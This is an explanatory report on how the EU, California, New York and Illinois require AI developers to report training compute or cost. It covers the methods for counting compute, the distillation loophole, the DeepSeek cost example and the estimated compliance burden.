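# Reporting AI Training Costs and Compute to Government: Compliance Burden and Information-Security Risk

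## What governments ask AI developers to report about compute and cost

AI compute and cost reporting means disclosing to a government how much computation, and sometimes how much money, went into making an AI model. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois use the amount of computation to decide which developers must meet their safety rules, but of the four, only the European Union also requires developers to report that amount. Academic proposals would require much more, up to a full set of accounts for each model.

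Reporting compute and cost to a government requires developers to keep and file records, which takes work, and it gives the government sensitive information that someone could steal, release or use for another purpose. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue for detailed accounts but list both problems as drawbacks that regulators should weigh.

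### Compute, cost and thresholds

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. A chip's speed is measured separately, in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled. A chip that sustains 10^15 operations per second performs 10^21 operations in a million seconds (about eleven and a half days), and ten thousand such chips together perform 10^25 in the same time.

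Development cost is the money spent on the technical work of making a model, mainly computation and data. Definitions differ on which expenses count. Casper and colleagues include curating data, training models, building the software around them and testing the result, but exclude salaries, general operations and hardware purchases.

A threshold is an amount of compute, spending or revenue above which a legal duty applies. Compute is a practical measure for several reasons. Models trained with more compute make fewer prediction errors and tend to be more capable, though capability improves much less smoothly. Developers have to reserve chips in advance, so they know before training begins roughly how much compute it will use, and outsiders can check the amount afterwards. Large training runs also cost millions of dollars, which keeps universities and small firms below the threshold without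 a special exemption.

A fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as algorithms improve. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites research estimating that better algorithms contribute the equivalent of a doubling of compute every nine months. If that pace held for three years, a developer could match a 10^25 FLOP model with about a sixteenth of the compute, well under a threshold set at that level. The article therefore treats a threshold as a first filter that triggers closer scrutiny, and recommends a mechanism for updating it. It also found no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Many published estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the stage in which a model first learns from a very large body of data. The European rules also count fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

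### Four degrees of disclosure

Reporting duties differ in how much information the government ends up holding. Some require only a notice that the developer has crossed a threshold or is about to. Others require a single total for compute or cost. Others still require an itemised record that lists each development activity with its compute, its cost and the reasoning behind any estimate or exclusion. The developer may have to file this record with the regulator, or it may keep the record and let officials inspect it.

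If a developer trained a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, it would use a notice to report that the model is above 10^26 FLOP and a total figure to report the full 3 × 10^26. In an itemised record, it would divide that total among pre-training, data generation and fine-tuning, and explain what it left out and why. Preparing such a record takes much the same work whether the developer files it or keeps it for inspection, but a filed record is stored in a government system even if no official ever has a question about it.

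Casper and colleagues propose the most developed template for an itemised record, as one of seven accounting principles. For every distinct activity in data curation, pre-training, fine-tuning or testing, the developer would describe the activity and its purpose, show the calculation and state the final compute and cost. It would also have to explain any estimate, any reliance on openly available resources, and any claim that the activity served only to reduce risk. Casper and colleagues compare this to the financial reports companies send to securities regulators. Their proposal was not written for any particular law.

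### The European Union requires a total figure

The EU's AI Act has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission enforces the chapter, and its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The reporting threshold is a hundred times higher, at 10^25 FLOP. Above it, Article 51(2) of the Act creates a presumption that the model has "high-impact capabilities". Models with these capabilities are classed as having "systemic risk", and their developers have extra duties on evaluation, incident reporting and cybersecurity.

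Article 52, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission once a model meets the threshold or the developer learns that it will. The notification must include the information necessary to demonstrate that the model meets the threshold. Under the guidelines, the developer reports its compute estimate to two significant figures (for example, 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP) and describes how it arrived at the estimate, including any approximations. Without the guidelines, a notification with no compute figure might satisfy Article 52.

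Two significant figures is fairly precise, since rounding changes any figure by at most about 5 per cent, and a figure of 2.3 by at most about 2 per cent. The Commission expects developers to estimate a model's cumulative compute before the large pre-training run starts and, if the estimate is above the threshold, to notify it within two weeks. The Commission can therefore hold a fairly precise figure for a model that does not yet exist. Developers whose estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring their actual and expected compute use, in case later training takes the model above it.

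A developer that disputes the classification may give the Commission more information. It may argue in its notification that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute, but it then bears the burden of proof. It should supply actual or forecast benchmark results, and the Commission strongly advises adding anything else that bears on capability, such as the model's architecture, number of parameters, number of training examples and training techniques. A rival would learn far more from this information than from the compute figure. The argument is optional, and making it does not suspend the developer's other duties.

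The Act separately requires technical documentation, which the developer draws up, keeps current and gives to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, on request. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice do this through a standard Model Documentation Form. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says they must keep the documentation for at least ten years after the model's release. It lists eight categories of content, one of which is energy and compute usage for training and running the model. None is development cost or a breakdown of compute by activity. Like an itemised record kept for inspection, the documentation stays with the developer until the AI Office requests it, but it does not have to itemise compute or cost.

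These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force in July 2026. The main changes described in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) are later deadlines for high-risk systems, new prohibitions and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office, rather than changes to these duties. The negotiators had kept the August 2026 date for general-purpose models, according to IP and Legal Filings' *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53*. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has announced that it will follow the guidelines' interpretation when enforcing the Act.

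### The lapsed federal plan in the United States

The American threshold of 10^26 operations comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order was the first working example of a compute threshold and required reporting on models above it, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, proposed a rule to make the reporting routine. Its announcement, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), described detailed reports on development activities, cybersecurity measures and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. Operators of large computing clusters would also have had to report.

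President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Bureau had finalized its proposed rule. States then adopted the threshold but not the federal questionnaire.

### California, New York and Illinois use compute as a trigger

California's SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broadly capable model with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. That count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The law imposes heavier duties on "large frontier developers", which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. It has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

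AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) contains the statute's full text, which lists what these companies must publish or send to the state. When releasing a model, a developer must publish a short report that includes items such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and publish a framework for managing such risks. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and large developers must also send it regular summaries of the risks from using their own models internally. The statute mentions compute in its definitions but does not require developers to report it. They do not have to tell the state that a model has crossed 10^26, although an official can usually infer this from the publication of the release report.

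That choice fits the purpose of the law. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies check their claims. A compute total would add little to that evidence, but it would help with the more basic problem of knowing whom the law covers. A developer that counts its compute too narrowly can conclude that it is exempt and file nothing that would expose the mistake. The legislature seems to have seen this difficulty, since it requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and consider whether outsiders could verify who falls under them.

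New York comes closer to requiring a notice. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file at a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people. Developers must renew it every two years, or sooner if the facts change, and a company that fails to file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day.

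Only companies above both thresholds have to file the statement, so officials learn from it that the company has trained, or started to train, at least one model past 10^26. They do not learn which model, when, or by how much.

Illinois copied this requirement in SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires a nearly identical statement from 1 January 2027, filed with the state's emergency management agency and renewed every year. The requirements for a safety framework and yearly outside audits start only in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

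| Regime | Threshold | What officials receive about compute or cost | Degree of disclosure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Compute to two significant figures and the estimation method; documentation with a compute entry on request | Total figure | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations; $500 million revenue for the heavier duties | Nothing | None | In force |
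| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue for the filing | A company statement that implies the thresholds are met | Notice, in effect | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue for the filing | A company statement that implies the thresholds are met | Notice, in effect | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| US Commerce proposal, 2024 | 10^26 operations in the parent order | Reports on development activities, security and test results | More than a notice, but not an itemised account | Lapsed |
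| Casper and colleagues | Separate compute and cost thresholds, amounts left open | Compute and cost for each activity, with reasons | Itemised record | Academic proposal |

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue plans to train a model using 3 × 10^26 FLOP and sell it in Europe and the United States. The European Commission should receive the compute figure within two weeks of the company's estimate, possibly before training starts. California's government never receives it. From January, the New York and Illinois governments will hold a list of the company's owners and a telephone number. If the model used 4 × 10^25 FLOP instead, and the company had no larger one, only the European duty would apply.

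### No law in force requires an itemised record or a cost record

None of the laws in force in December 2026 requires a developer to give the government an itemised record of compute or to keep one for inspection, and none requires any record of development cost. The two American laws due to start in January do not change this. Development cost is not a trigger in any of these four laws either. The three states' financial test is annual revenue, which covers a company's whole business and does not measure what it spent on a model. The European filing comes closest to an itemised record, with a single figure and an account of the method behind it.

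Objections about burden and security that would be serious against the Casper template are much weaker against a request for a two-digit number or a list of shareholders. Still, a company near a compute threshold has to count its compute to find out whether the law applies, and a careful one will keep its calculations in case a regulator disagrees.

Officials can also ask for more. The Commission can request information under its enforcement powers. In New York and Illinois, the disclosure statement must contain "all the information required by" the receiving office, and New York's office may consider additional reporting requirements if it finds that they would serve safety and transparency. A regulator could try to use those clauses to obtain compute totals, but it would have to explain why, since the items the two statutes list for the statement concern identity, ownership and contacts.

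Congress could remove some of these state requirements. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in 2026. The draft keeps the 10^26 threshold and most of the states' safety paperwork but omits the ownership filings. For three years, it would also bar states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. If Congress passed the draft in that form, New York and Illinois would probably lose their notices, and the Forum's account describes no requirement to report a compute figure in their place.

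## How a developer counts compute and cost

A developer can measure training compute from its hardware, by recording how many chips ran and for how long, or from the model, by calculating how many operations its size and training data required. Both methods are simple multiplication. Deciding which activities to count is harder, and the published rules differ enough that the choice of rules can determine whether a model crosses a legal threshold.

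### Counting from the hardware

The European Commission's guidelines give the hardware formula for compute as C = N × L × H × U. N is the number of chips, L is their running time in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed, and U is utilisation, the share of that peak that the run achieved. Chips fall short of their peak because they spend time waiting for data to move through memory and for earlier calculations to finish. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, puts typical utilisation for language models at 20 to 60 per cent.

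Suppose a developer runs 40,000 chips for 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation. Each chip has a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, the figure the Commission uses for Nvidia's H100.

- At peak speed, the 40,000 chips together perform 3.96 × 10^19 operations per second.
- Ninety days is 7.776 million seconds, so the most they could perform is 3.08 × 10^26 operations.
- At 40 per cent utilisation, they perform about 1.2 × 10^26.
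- Each chip runs for 2,160 hours, which makes 86.4 million chip-hours in all.
- At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $173 million.

The run exceeds the European threshold of 10^25 operations and the American one of 10^26, but it passes the American threshold only if utilisation is above about 32.5 per cent. At 20 per cent, the same chips would perform 6.2 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. The cost is $173 million whatever the utilisation, because the developer pays by the hour.

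A chip's peak speed depends on the number format, and roughly doubles when the number of bits is halved. The Commission counts every operation equally whatever the format, so the developer has to use the peak for the format it trained in. If a chip handles several formats at once, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak for the smallest one, which may overstate the total.

The hardware method counts everything that runs on the developer's own chips, including unusual training techniques that no formula covers. However, it cannot divide the total between two processes that share a chip or measure work done on someone else's hardware, such as queries to another company's model.

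### Counting from the model

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model's parameters are the numbers adjusted during training. For each training token, the model makes a prediction (the forward pass) and then calculates how each parameter should change (the backward pass). The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter and the backward pass about four, so training compute is about 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A model with one trillion parameters and 20.5 trillion training tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, the same as the 40,000-chip run.

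This formula leaves out some calculations that grow with the length of the text, but the error is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compared the formula's 3.8 × 10^25 with a detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6 per cent.

The formula suits dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them, and Erben and colleagues count only those. Whether a developer counts the active parameters or all of them can decide whether a law applies. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting the active parameters gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, well below the European threshold, while counting all of them gives 6.0 × 10^25, well above it.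 The Commission offers the short formula only for some dense models. Its general rule, which multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each pass, leads to the lower figure.

Across 23 models, Erben and colleagues found that the two methods' estimates differed by an average factor of 1.4. They recommend that developers report both estimates, partly because a large gap could reveal an error or an undercount, and that regulators use the geometric mean. The European Commission accepts either method, or any other, if the developer judges the result accurate to within 30 per cent. A reported 1.2 × 10^26 could therefore represent anything from 8.4 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26, so the two significant figures in a European notification suggest more precision than the Commission requires.

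### Turning chip-hours into money

The cost of compute is chip-hours multiplied by an hourly price, and the price is often an assumption. DeepSeek used $2 an hour in its V3 report. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the cloud company RunPod's rates on 28 April 2026, which were $2.49 to $2.69 an hour for an H100. At those rates, the 40,000-chip run would cost $215 million to $232 million. RunPod's rates are for on-demand rental, and a company that reserves 40,000 chips for three months can probably negotiate a lower price.

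*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates from V3's design that training took about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. But it puts the cost at $2.9 million, compared with DeepSeek's $5.6 million, mostly because it assumes a lower price for computation.

A developer that owns its chips has no rental bill, and Casper and colleagues exclude hardware purchases from development cost. The developer would therefore need another way to price the use of its chips, most obviously a market rental rate. It would also have to add what it paid for data and for queries to other companies' models.

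### The seven principles

When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute, according to the research group Epoch AI, so the treatment of everything else mattered little. Developers now also use substantial compute to generate data, to train models on the output of other models and to improve reasoning after pre-training. Casper and colleagues propose seven principles for deciding what to count and how to report it:

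1. Count all the technical costs and compute that the developer spends on the way to the final system, even if the work was not strictly necessary or did not train the final model directly.
2. Exclude what it cost to produce existing resources that are openly available for free.
3. Exclude activities that serve only to reduce risks to society and do not make the model more capable.
4. Allow reasonable estimates where the developer cannot practically obtain exact figures.
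5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, so that crossing either one triggers the rules.
7. Update the thresholds and standards regularly, for example every three or six months.

Separate thresholds for cost and compute matter because a developer could stay below a single threshold by changing its mix of human-written and model-generated text. Human-written text is expensive but uses no compute, while model-generated text is cheap but uses a lot. As for regular updates, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that the Commission had not committed to changing the 10^25 threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to.

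Each entry in the itemised report has six parts. For the 40,000-chip run, the developer would report totals of 1.2 × 10^26 operations and $173 million. It would have to explain how it arrived at 40 per cent utilisation and $2 an hour, and name any open resources the run relied on, such as a public dataset. It could not claim that a pre-training run served only to reduce risk.

Fine-tuning that teaches the model to refuse criminal requests would need a separate entry. To exclude it from the total, the developer would have to justify the claim that this work only reduces risk, so an exclusion would not shorten the report.

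### Where the counting rules differ

Casper and colleagues found only two earlier sets of public guidelines. One was the Commission's, which they read in draft. The other was a 2024 *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies. The table compares Casper and colleagues' proposal with the Forum's brief and the Commission's final guidelines.

| Activity | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission, final version | Casper and colleagues |
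|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded runs | Excluded | Excluded if they helped only through lessons that people learnt | Counted |
| Generating synthetic data | No explicit rule | Counted, including rejected samples, unless the data are public | Counted |
| Training a teacher model | No explicit rule | Excluded | Counted |
| Safety work | No explicit rule | Testing excluded, fine-tuning counted | Excluded if it only reduces risks to society |
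| Open resources | No explicit rule | Public synthetic data excluded, existing model weights counted | Excluded, with a possible exception for the developer's own recent releases |

The disagreement over discarded runs is about what a count should measure. The Forum excludes them because the final model does not explicitly contain information from them. Erben and colleagues agree, and compare these runs to earlier research that benefits the whole field. Casper and colleagues want the count to cover the whole project, and argue that excluding discarded runs would let developers leave out substantial parts of their work. They admit that some cases have no clear answer, such as basic research that a company later uses in several models.

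Under the Commission's rule on synthetic data, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute used to generate all 100. It does not have to count the compute for publicly accessible synthetic data, because such data may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), for example, reports that some web pages in DeepSeek's training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

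Casper and colleagues exempt safety work so that a compute threshold does not discourage it. Erben and colleagues warn against such exemptions, because safety techniques can also make a model more capable and the two effects are hard to separate. Under the Commission's rule, developers can exclude testing that only diagnoses problems, but they must count any training that changes the model's parameters, whatever its purpose. This is easier to check than a developer's motives, though it does not exempt safety training.

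The rules for open resources also produce very different totals. Under Casper and colleagues' proposal, a developer could build on another company's open model without counting the compute that went into it. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that builds existing weights (a model's trained parameters) into its own model must count the compute that produced them, although separate rules apply to companies that modify someone else's model. Casper and colleagues say the Forum excludes open resources too, but the brief has no explicit rule on them.

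### The distillation loophole

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a more capable "teacher". The student can gain much of the teacher's ability with far less training. If the developer counts only the student's training, a very capable model can appear to have needed little compute. Casper and colleagues call this the distillation loophole and argue that accounting standards may have little effect unless they close it.

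Suppose the 40,000-chip run produced the one-trillion-parameter model described earlier. The developer uses that model to generate five trillion tokens of private training data, then trains a 100-billion-parameter student model on that data.

| What the developer counts | Operations | Thresholds crossed |
|---|---|---|
| The student's training only | 3 × 10^24 | None |
| Also the generation of the data | 1.3 × 10^25 | European |
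| Also the teacher's training | 1.4 × 10^26 | European and American |

A developer following the Forum's brief could report the smallest of the three figures. The Commission's guidelines would produce the middle figure, and Casper and colleagues' proposal would produce the largest. Counting the compute used to generate training data does not fully close the loophole. If the teacher model generated half as much text, the Commission's total would fall to about 6.5 × 10^24, below the European threshold, even though the student had the same teacher.

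Casper and colleagues praised the European Commission's draft for counting the compute used to train teacher models, but the final guidelines let developers exclude it. The exclusion may have less effect because the guidelines also treat a provider's later work on a model as part of that model's lifecycle. The Commission mentions distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where a lifecycle begins and ends. On one reading, a student model that a company distils from its own large model would share the teacher's classification. That reading would not cover a student distilled from another company's model.

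### Testing the DeepSeek example

Casper and colleagues illustrate the loophole with DeepSeek-V3. They write that DeepSeek made V3 partly by distilling its more powerful R1 model, and that the widely quoted $6 million budget excludes R1's training. In their view, this made the project look far cheaper than it was.

DeepSeek's own report confirms the omission. The company calculated $5.576 million by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by $2 per chip-hour, and it says this covers only V3's official training. It also says that "an internal DeepSeek-R1 model" generated data for V3's fine-tuning.

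The omitted amount seems to be small, though. DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model, so V3's cost already includes the expensive pre-training and leaves out only R1's additional training. The updated *DeepSeek-R1* paper reports that this training used 512 chips for 198 hours and then for about 80 more, plus 5,000 chip-hours to create data. That is roughly 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour, which would raise V3's cost by about 5 per cent, to $5.87 million.

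Casper and colleagues could not have checked this, because DeepSeek had not yet released the figure when they wrote. CTV News reported that the figure was not in the January 2025 version and first appeared in the one published in *Nature*. Erben and colleagues had cited an estimate that about 20 per cent of R1's compute went into training after the base model, around four times the share that DeepSeek's figures imply.

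These are the company's own numbers, and the internal model that taught V3 may have cost more or less than the R1 that DeepSeek released. Still, they suggest that distillation explains little of the gap between the quoted price and the full cost. The quoted price also excludes DeepSeek's earlier research and its ablation experiments, which are trial runs that change one design choice to measure its effect. For one comparison, DeepSeek trained two models with 20.9 billion active parameters on 578 billion tokens each. By the 6 × P × D formula, the pair took about 1.4 × 10^23 operations, or just over 4 per cent of V3's pre-training. This single design test therefore used almost as large a share as R1's additional training, and DeepSeek gives no total for such work. The example supports Casper and colleagues' argument for counting discarded runs more strongly than their argument for counting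 teacher models.

### Stricter counting makes a longer record

Each rule that closes a loophole adds at least one line to the record. In the example above, a developer that counts only the student's training needs one line. Under the Commission's rule, it needs another for the generated data and must track the samples it rejected. Under Casper and colleagues' proposal, it must also account for the teacher, including the teacher's own data, fine-tuning and discarded runs. Each entry has six parts, so ten activities would require sixty answers.

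The developer has to measure every line, which means recording which chips it uses for which activity as the work happens. It also has to justify its estimates and exclusions, and to protect the result, since a detailed record can contain information it keeps secret. Erben and colleagues note that the model-based method requires details of the model's design and the size of the training dataset, which companies may consider proprietary, while figures on chip use are usually less sensitive.

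A minimum size for entries would shorten the record. The Forum accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5 per cent. Erben and colleagues go further, suggesting that developers need not track activities in detail if together they use less than 20 per cent of training compute. R1's additional training would fall below that limit if it were the only item left out. But an activity that uses little compute can still add an important capability, so Erben and colleagues would let the regulator ask for details of any technique that worried it.

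Casper and colleagues do not propose a minimum size below which developers would not have to record an activity. They concede that strict accounting can create regulatory burden and information-security risk, but they do not estimate either.

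## How much work the reporting takes

No developer appears to have published how many hours it spends reporting compute or cost to a government. The most detailed official estimate is for a rule that the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in 2024. The Bureau expected the reporting to take 5,000 hours a year across all the companies covered. Trade groups replied that this was much too low, but none offered a figure of its own. If five or more companies shared the work, even ten times as many hours would cost each of them less than 1 per cent of the price of a large training run. Delays and legal exposure could cost more than the paperwork.

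### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

The proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) applied to US companies and residents that were training a model with more than 10^26 operations or acquiring a very large computing cluster, or planned to do either within six months. A cluster counted if its theoretical peak was above 10^20 operations per second and its machines were linked at more than 300 gigabits per second. Reaching that peak takes about 101,000 Nvidia H100 chips, so the 40,000-chip run described earlier would have fallen below the cluster threshold, though it would have passed the model threshold. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, puts the capital cost of a 100,000-chip cluster at $3 billion to $5 billion.

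The reporting would have followed a fixed calendar:

- By 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, the company would e-mail a notice of the covered activities it planned for the next six months.
- The Bureau would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.
- If a filing was incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct it, and another 14 each time the correction fell short.
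- If the Bureau wanted an answer clarified, the company would have seven days, though it could ask for an extension.
- Once it had no more covered activities, the company would confirm this every quarter for seven quarters.

Suppose a company started a single 90-day run on 1 June and planned nothing else. Its first notice would be due in January, more than four months before training began. It would file again in April and July, and probably in October to cover the end of the run. The seven confirmations would then continue until July two years later. That makes eleven filings over two and a half years, most of them a line or two long.

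Answering the questions would have taken far more work than filing the notices. The questions had to cover the company's training activities and how it protected them, who owned and held the model's weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous capabilities. The Bureau could also ask about anything else that affected safety or national security. Compute accounts would have been a small part of the answers at most, so the 5,000 hours are an estimate for a broad safety questionnaire rather than for itemised compute records.

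### Where the 333-hour figure comes from

The Bureau expected between zero and 15 companies to be above the thresholds. Trade groups divided the Bureau's estimate of 5,000 hours in total by 15 and got 333 hours per company, or about eight working weeks for one person. The Bureau did not publish the 333-hour figure or explain how it had reached 5,000. It had sent developers a compulsory survey on the same subjects in January 2024 and could have asked them how long it took.

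The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) described 333 hours as the maximum the Bureau expected per company. If the total is fixed, 333 is the lowest possible average, because fewer companies would mean more hours for each. With five companies, the average would be 1,000 hours.

The Bureau did not convert its hours into money. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) quotes hourly wages that economists used to assess new privacy rules in California: $42.67 for compliance officers, $91.14 for software developers and $100.61 for lawyers. The table applies the lawyers' wage to every hour and compares the result with the $173 million cost of the 40,000-chip run.

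| Companies sharing the 5,000 hours | Hours per company | Yearly cost per company | Share of the run's cost | Share with ten times the hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 333 | $33,500 | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 1,000 | $101,000 | 0.06% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 5,000 | $503,000 | 0.3% | 2.9% |

These wages leave out benefits and overheads, and leading AI companies pay much more. Rinehart also gives a contractor rate of $395 an hour for programmers. At that rate, ten times 1,000 hours would cost $3.95 million, or 2.3 per cent of the run's cost. That is no longer trivial, but it assumes a tenfold error, a small group of respondents and contractor prices. The run is also modest by current standards, since *Sovereign by necessity?* puts training programmes for 2026's leading models in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

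Reporting adds a larger share to the cost of a training run at lower thresholds, because the paperwork does not shrink in proportion to the model. At the same prices, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, and 10,000 hours of a lawyer's time would add 7 per cent. The Bureau also planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, with a threshold of only 10^23 operations. A run of that size costs about $140,000, so even 333 hours would add almost a quarter.

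### The industry's objections

Three trade groups told the Bureau that its estimate was too low. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) cited industry experience and wrote that the estimate "vastly underestimates" the work. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) cited its members' experience. The Chamber, which had surveyed its members, gave the most specific reason. It said a company would have to coordinate the teams that run its computing infrastructure, build its models, test them and forecast customers' demand for compute, along with the lawyers who support each team.

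None of the three gave a number of hours, though some of their members had probably answered the Bureau's January survey and could have counted them. A high count would have helped their case. The objection is still plausible, because a questionnaire that passes through five departments takes longer than writing the answers alone, and the Bureau showed no calculations that address this.

All three also objected to quarterly filing. The Chamber wanted annual reports, while CCIA and SIIA would have accepted annual or half-yearly ones. CCIA asked for 60 days to answer questions instead of 30. Annual filing would mean fewer rounds of internal review, but it would probably not cut the work to a quarter, since the company would still have to describe the same models and tests. The groups also asked whether a company had to keep reporting a cluster it had already reported. The Bureau had said that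 a company with no changes could send a simple notification, but CCIA found the rule's wording unclear.

Rinehart also cites Peko Wan, chief executive of the cryptocurrency payments company Pundi X, who told a trade publication that the rule could cost companies $570,000 to $815,500 a year. Rinehart gives no method for those figures, and Pundi X does not develop frontier models. In addition, Rinehart asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers. ChatGPT estimated 280 hours for the first year, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. Rinehart concludes from this and similar tests that official estimates tend to be too low. However, ChatGPT's estimate for this rule was below 333 hours, and the chatbots had no records of how long the work took.

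Official estimates of paperwork burden can be too low or too high. Rinehart cites a 2018 review of 200 such estimates by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. One estimate was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours.

### Estimates for the European and state laws

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), the most relevant European estimate, puts the cost of compliance at 0.07 per cent of the investment in a model trained with 10^26 operations, 0.42 per cent at 10^25 and 1.34 per cent at 10^24. The think tank based these figures on public data, interviews with experts and the costs of similar work in other regulated industries, and called its calculations "back-of-the-envelope". It used a draft of the Act that was stricter than the final law, and it was arguing for strict rules at the time.

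For a 10^26 model, the total is about €1.4 million:

- €644,000 for internal testing by a team of five over a little more than five months
- €410,000 for outside testing
- €360,000 for technical documentation and a quality management system

The percentage is so low partly because The Future Society divided its cost estimate by almost €2 billion, which includes the full purchase price of the chips. The same work would come to a little under 1 per cent of the $173 million rental cost of the 40,000-chip run. Most of that work is not reporting. The European Commission lists notification as only one of four extra duties for models with systemic risk. Technical documentation is the part of the estimate closest to a written record, and The Future Society took its cost from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment. That study put it at €20,000 to €30,000 for a high-risk AI system, such as one used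 in hiring.

Some published estimates are much higher. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats estimates that the Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models and add as much as 17 per cent to development costs. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) also uses the 17 per cent figure. That figure comes from a 2021 study written before the Act had a chapter on general-purpose models, so it does not measure the duties that now apply to them. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports an estimate by Germany's Federal Statistical Office of about $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year afterwards, but that estimate is also for high-risk systems. The EU's Code of Practice, which does cover general-purpose models, gives no compliance cost.

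There is even less evidence on the American state laws. The official fiscal analysis of California's SB 53 covers the state's costs but gives no estimate for developers. New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), so companies have had less than a month to use it. The disclosure statement should take little time to complete, because a large company already knows its owners and addresses. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes the reports and audits in the draft federal act but does not estimate their cost. The draft's sponsors have since introduced part of it as a bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

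### Setting up and keeping up

A company does some of the work only once, when it decides whether the law covers it, chooses a counting method and sets up its systems to record which chips it uses for which activity. After that, it has to update its figures, answer questions and keep up with changes in the rules.

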